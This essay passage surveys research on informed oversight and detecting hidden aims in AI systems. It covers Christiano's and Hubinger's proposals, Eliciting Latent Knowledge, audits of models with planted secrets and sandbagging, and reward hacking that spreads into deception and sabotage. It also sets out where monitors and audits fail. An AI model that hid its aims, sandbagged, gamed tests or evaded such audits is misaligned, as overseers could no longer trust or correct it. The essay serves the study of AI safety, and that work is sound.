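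How quickly training makes malicious agents rarer relative to honest ones depends on how much the malicious purpose lowers their score. Suppose an honest agent scores 0.6 on average and a malicious one scores 0.599, because it occasionally passes over the best-looking plan. If each round of training makes agents more common in proportion to their scores, as in the plagiarism example, the ratio of malicious to honest agents takes about 415 rounds to halve. If the malicious purpose doesn't lower the score at all, the ratio stays the same.

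The other commenter replied that the argument holds in theory, but that reinforcement learning in practice is not guaranteed to find the best possible agent. Training usually makes small adjustments to one system, and it can get stuck where no small adjustment helps, even though a very different system would score higher. The commenter saw inner optimizers as one example of that danger. If researchers solved informed oversight, they could hope to argue that the overseer would notice any inner optimizer that training produced.

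This confused the first commenter further. Christiano's plan already had a separate part for inner optimizers, which dealt with catastrophic behaviour in the worst case. A machine that copies art didn't look like a catastrophe or an inner optimizer, so the commenter was unsure whether informed oversight was another name for the worst-case problem or one way of solving it.

Christiano answered that informed oversight seemed to be a prerequisite for both giving the correct rewards in reinforcement learning, which was its purpose in 2016, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainers look for inputs that make a system behave unacceptably and then train it not to. When the commenter asked whether informed oversight was therefore entirely part of the worst-case problem, Christiano said it wasn't, because ordinary reinforcement learning needs it too.

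In adversarial training, somebody has to find an input on which the system might misbehave, run the system on it, recognise the misbehaviour and correct it. Informed oversight lets the overseer recognise the misbehaviour. Without it, she might stage exactly the right situation and still reward the system for a program in which it had hidden a fault, because the program looked fine. But she can't use informed oversight to find that situation. Christiano listed figuring out under what conditions the agent would behave differently as a separate goal.

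### What the 2016 version lacks

In the 2016 problem, the overseer's score *B(x, y)* depends on an input and an output. Even if the score is completely accurate, it evaluates only outputs that the agent has actually produced. Claiming that the agent has no dangerous hidden aim means claiming that *A(x)* would be acceptable for every input *x* that might arise. Ten thousand correct scores don't establish what *A* would do with an input that wasn't among those scored.

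The overseer therefore needs two things that the 2016 version doesn't give her: inputs the agent hasn't yet seen, and access to the agent itself as well as its outputs. The 2016 version does suggest that she might read the agent's computation, but only to judge the output in front of her. To find a hidden aim, she would have to use that computation to predict outputs the agent hasn't yet produced.

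Testing a system on new inputs might be enough to expose a harmful hidden aim. Christiano expected an inner optimizer either to do badly on training inputs, where continued training might correct it, or to behave in a manifestly unacceptable way on some possible input. An aim that never led to bad behaviour on any possible input would do no harm, so the overseer could look only for bad behaviour and ignore questions about what a system "really" wants.

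The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to try, so the overseer would have to work out where to look from the system's internals or from a good theory of how such systems go wrong. Some situations also can't be staged convincingly. Testers can tell a system that nobody is able to stop it, but they can't make this true without creating the danger they are testing for.

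Christiano also told the commenter that informed oversight is the step that tries to make the overseer "actually more capable", in the stronger sense of knowing everything the agent knows. The 2016 texts had assumed an overseer that was more capable overall and shown that this wasn't enough. By 2019 he was treating the stronger kind of capability as something researchers had to achieve.

### Ramanujan's intuitions

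In a related discussion, Christiano considered how an overseer should treat a source whose judgements are good for reasons she can't follow. The example was the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down many theorems without proving them. If an overseer has checked hundreds of his claims and found them true, can she rely on the next one, which nobody can check?

Christiano allowed the overseer to use an intuition "because it works", as long as it only makes predictions that she can confirm in the same way as the ones that earned her trust. If the intuition also implies things she can't check, she has to justify it further. She can still argue from the record that Ramanujan's method produces true statements in general, but only if she thought, before she saw the record, that this was more plausible than the method producing true statements only in the cases she can check. The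 record can't help her choose between these two hypotheses, because both predict it equally well.

A commenter worried that the less welcome explanation might remain almost 50% likely, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and the argument doesn't imply any particular number. But relying on many judgements is a concern even when each is much more certain. If the overseer is 90% confident in each of ten independent sources and needs all of them to be reliable, she can be only about 35% confident that they all are.

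Christiano's other answer was that a source reliable only where the overseer can check it is probably not catastrophic by itself. A student who has learned a rule that fails for very large numbers will make mistakes with them, but nothing makes those mistakes add up to a disaster. The danger comes from a source that is trying to push events in a particular direction. Christiano described one that makes true statements to earn trust and will eventually exploit that trust for its own advantage. Something is going on inside that source that its statements don't show, and he said the overseer has to know about it.

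In the later version of informed oversight, Christiano expanded what the overseer must know to include what the process behind an output is doing, as well as facts about the output itself. An overseer who met this standard would find a treacherous system's hidden aim. The 2016 argument didn't require this broader knowledge because it assumed an agent that pursues only its score.

The commenter then asked whether the overseer could just make sure that a system isn't doing anything malign, without understanding how it works. Christiano replied that she needs to understand which facts the system "knows". He said that this isn't "value-loaded" and doesn't depend on anyone's notion of what is malign, but is still less than understanding everything the system does. He compared it with linear regression, a standard method of fitting a weighted sum to data. A person who runs a regression would find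 it much harder to choose the weights by hand, but the finished formula probably doesn't "know" anything that she doesn't.

An overseer who looks for facts doesn't have to define malign behaviour in advance, so she is less likely to miss a kind she hasn't thought of. But she has to recover many facts unrelated to safety, and then notice which facts matter. Christiano conceded that the idea was still fuzzy and that making it precise was one of the big research questions.

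Some hidden aims may not appear among the facts a system knows. A system could favour one company's products in its recommendations without being able to predict or report that it does so. By Taylor and colleagues' standard for having beliefs, it wouldn't know about its own bias. A system that deliberately waits for an opportunity, however, has to use information about what would happen if it acted now. An overseer who recovered everything the system knew would find that information and have a strong reason for suspicion. Recovering the system's knowledge would therefore probably reveal deliberate treachery more reliably than unwitting bias.

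### Looking inside the model

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on inner optimizers, used "informed oversight" in the same comments to mean a method of inspecting the model itself. In his version, training uses two signals. One specifies what answers the model should give. An overseer who examines the model provides the other, which pushes the model to be transparent and confirms that it is doing the right thing. He described this as a technique for problems inside the model, and expected other methods to choose the right answers to train on.

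The overseer in Hubinger's proposal is an earlier version of the model, strengthened with extra time and help. It inspects the series of models that training has produced and looks for any sign that one of them is developing an attack. If it finds one, the trainers return to a point before the attack began to develop and train differently from there. If oversight works up to some point and fails after it, the overseer can find that point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 inspections for a million models.

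This requires training to change the model slowly enough that a strengthened earlier version can always oversee the current one. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods didn't change models this gradually. The commenter was less sure, because people can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is leading and jump straight there, and a learning algorithm might do the same. The commenter also asked what "look for any attacks" would involve and how the overseer could be confident of finding them all. Hubinger replied that this was the hard part and still a very open question. He hoped the overseer would approve only models she could verify were transparent, so she wouldn't need a list of every possible attack.

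An overseer who looks only for bad intentions can also miss problems. The commenter imagined an agent that thinks about something unrelated to the overseer, in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in how she evaluates outputs. Training favours this line of thought because it earns a very high reward. The agent isn't trying to attack anybody, so the overseer would find no hidden aim, yet its outputs are bad and get high scores. Hubinger thought that the flaw would develop gradually enough for her to catch it in an earlier model, and that an overseer who knew everything the model knew would be hard to exploit. Still, the example shows that an overseer needs to find hidden features of outputs as well as hidden aims.

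*Internal target information for AI oversight* describes the overseer's task more directly, as preventing catastrophes caused by AI agents with the wrong objectives. The post explores the idea that an agent's internals may contain information about its true objective, which an overseer with sufficiently strong tools could detect. For example, if an agent chooses actions by comparing their results with a target, some part of its computation presumably represents that target. The overseer could then look for it before the agent does anything wrong. But an agent may not have such a clear structure, and the overseer would still have to work out what its internal states represent.

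"Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a December 2021 report by Christiano and two colleagues at the nonprofit he had founded, the Alignment Research Center, describes the difficulty of reading an AI system's internal states. In its example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a picture, the camera might still show a diamond. The system's internal predictions may include the theft, so its owners train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system knows.

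The owners can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. That training could produce a reporter that translates the system's knowledge into honest answers, or one that says what a person watching the camera would believe. Both would give the same answer in every case the owners can check, so the training can't distinguish them. They would differ when the system knows something the owners can't see, which is the situation the owners built the reporter for.

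An overseer who can't learn what a system would do by scoring its outputs may turn to a tool that reads its internals. But if she can test the tool only on known cases, she faces the problem of the 10,000 checks again, because it may not work on other cases. The tool might still work, since a reporter that honestly translates what the system knows might be simpler or easier to learn than one that imitates a person's beliefs. The 2021 report looked for a method that would work even if the honest reporter were neither, and found a possible counterexample to each of its proposals.

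### Audits of models with planted secrets

To test whether investigators can find hidden aims, researchers need models in which they already know what is hidden. Hubinger and colleagues created an early example for "Sleeper Agents" (2024), training language models to write safe code under most conditions but insert vulnerabilities when the prompt indicated a particular year. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Like the waiting system in the table, the models produced sound outputs in nearly all circumstances.

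In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret and an investigator tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues used this method in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). They also introduced a technique in which the investigator has the model write the user's next message in a conversation. A model that has learned to hide its secret when it answers as the assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

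In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to many models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each play a fictional AI system with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, can show up in almost any conversation, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only when a relevant subject comes up.

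For each behaviour, some models learned from example conversations that showed it and others from 40,000 fictional documents that described it. Many models at first readily admitted to their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of discouraging admissions gave 56 models.

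The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under audit and usually had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 audits per tool.

| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
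|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer had to begin with | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal states to make it more honest | 22.3% |

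In the three most successful set-ups, a second AI model wrote a wide range of inputs for the investigator. When the investigator used the same three techniques but wrote the inputs itself, it succeeded in only about 35% of audits, no more often than with conversation alone. This supports the view that the overseer needs inputs that are new to the system, and that finding useful ones is a large part of the work. The techniques also require more control over the model than an ordinary user has.

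The kind of input also determined which hidden behaviours the investigator found, so neither kind was a safe substitute for the other. The investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits by conversation alone, but in only 37 with Petri's records. It found a tendency to defer to users in 17 audits by conversation alone and in 41 with Petri's records. Petri's default scenarios mostly test whether a model will commit serious sabotage, so they covered some behaviours much better than others.

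Tools that examine a model's internal states helped less. For models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against admissions, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. The internal states may still contain the information, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce good evidence in separate tests and still not help the investigator, which sometimes used them too little, failed to separate useful results from noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion.

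The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With varied passages to continue, it succeeded in over 80% of audits of the models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from examples, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against admissions. The lower success rates on these models are more relevant, because a system that acquired an aim by being rewarded for acting on it would probably have read no documents describing that aim.

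All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator was told this, so the experiment can't show how often it would report one in a model that had none. The investigator also makes ten guesses per audit, which would leave a real overseer with many false leads to follow up. Most of the planted behaviours are more like bad habits than long-term plans, and an investigator that can discover that a model flatters people may not be able to discover a plan the model is waiting to carry out.

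An imperfect audit can still lower an overseer's suspicion of a hidden aim, which 10,000 clean outputs couldn't do. Suppose an audit finds a hidden aim 58% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. An overseer with a 10% suspicion who runs it once and finds nothing should lower her suspicion to about 4.5%. Further audits would lower it again only if each had a new chance of finding an aim that the earlier ones missed. If the same tool always misses the same kind of aim, she learns no more about that kind by running it again than by repeating the original checks.

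### Games with human investigators

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a team of people investigated ten models for sandbagging without knowing how another team had prepared them. Human investigators can follow up on odd results and change their approach. In the paper's assessment, people were still better at this kind of detection than automated agents, which had severe limitations.

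But a blind game can't be repeated with the same investigators, because afterwards they know the answers. The paper covers one team and ten models, and doesn't estimate how often its methods would succeed. It treats the game as a way to discover how detection fails, and says that it provides no quantitative guarantee. The researchers explored several of the methods that looked promising, including two that read the models' internal states, only after the game had ended and they knew which models were sandbagging. It is much easier to find a signal of sandbagging in models already known to be sandbagging than to identify those models from the signal.

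Researchers can repeat automated audits hundreds of times. Human audits are probably better, but so far there have been too few to measure how well they work. Both have used secrets that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of methods for explaining what language models do, points out that planting a secret usually involves a narrow round of extra training, and that results can vary significantly with how that training was done. It is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help as much with ones that arise naturally. Narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find, or a natural aim may be easier to detect because it affects more of what the model does. Researchers can't settle this by planting more secrets, because they don't know how planted secrets differ from natural ones.

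### Can a missed flaw produce a bad aim?

The flaws an overseer misses and the aims she fails to find may be connected, because an agent rewarded for cheating might develop hidden aims as well as learn to cheat. If so, an overseer who caught every flaw would prevent some hidden aims from forming, though she couldn't detect the ones that formed anyway.

The concern comes from an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. But they had chosen the bad examples themselves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines whether the same thing happens when a model learns to cheat in reinforcement learning, as it might if an overseer missed the cheating.

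One model in that study was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to trick the tests on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the main test for broad misalignment, as did the other models trained to cheat. When the researchers looked for subtler problems, they found that the cheating had spread a little beyond the programming tests. In a test of deception involving tools, the model became more deceptive as its training went on, while a comparison model became less so.

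The study also examined the internal features of versions of GPT-4o trained to cheat. One feature was more active in these models than in models trained on secure code, but less active than in broadly misaligned models. An overseer relying on the main test would have seen no difference between a cheating model and an honest one. The feature's activity suggests that they did differ, but it doesn't show that the cheating model had a hidden aim.

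In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a stronger effect. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. After further training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in conversations and would have passed a check that used only those, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own.

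This is the best evidence so far that missed flaws can lead to something like a bad aim. In both studies, the models began by passing tests without doing the work, a fault that a better overseer could have caught in their outputs. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Anthropic's researchers had told their model about the cheating methods in advance, and the effect was much weaker in the o3-mini model, which had learned to cheat during its reinforcement learning. Differences between the tests and between the models could also explain the weaker effect.

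An overseer who caught every flaw would avoid rewarding flawed work, but the agent could still learn a hidden aim. An agent that has earned correct scores for 10,000 original essays may have learned to value good essays, high marks, or being kept in use. All three aims would have led it to write the same essays, so no correction to the scores would have favoured one over the others.
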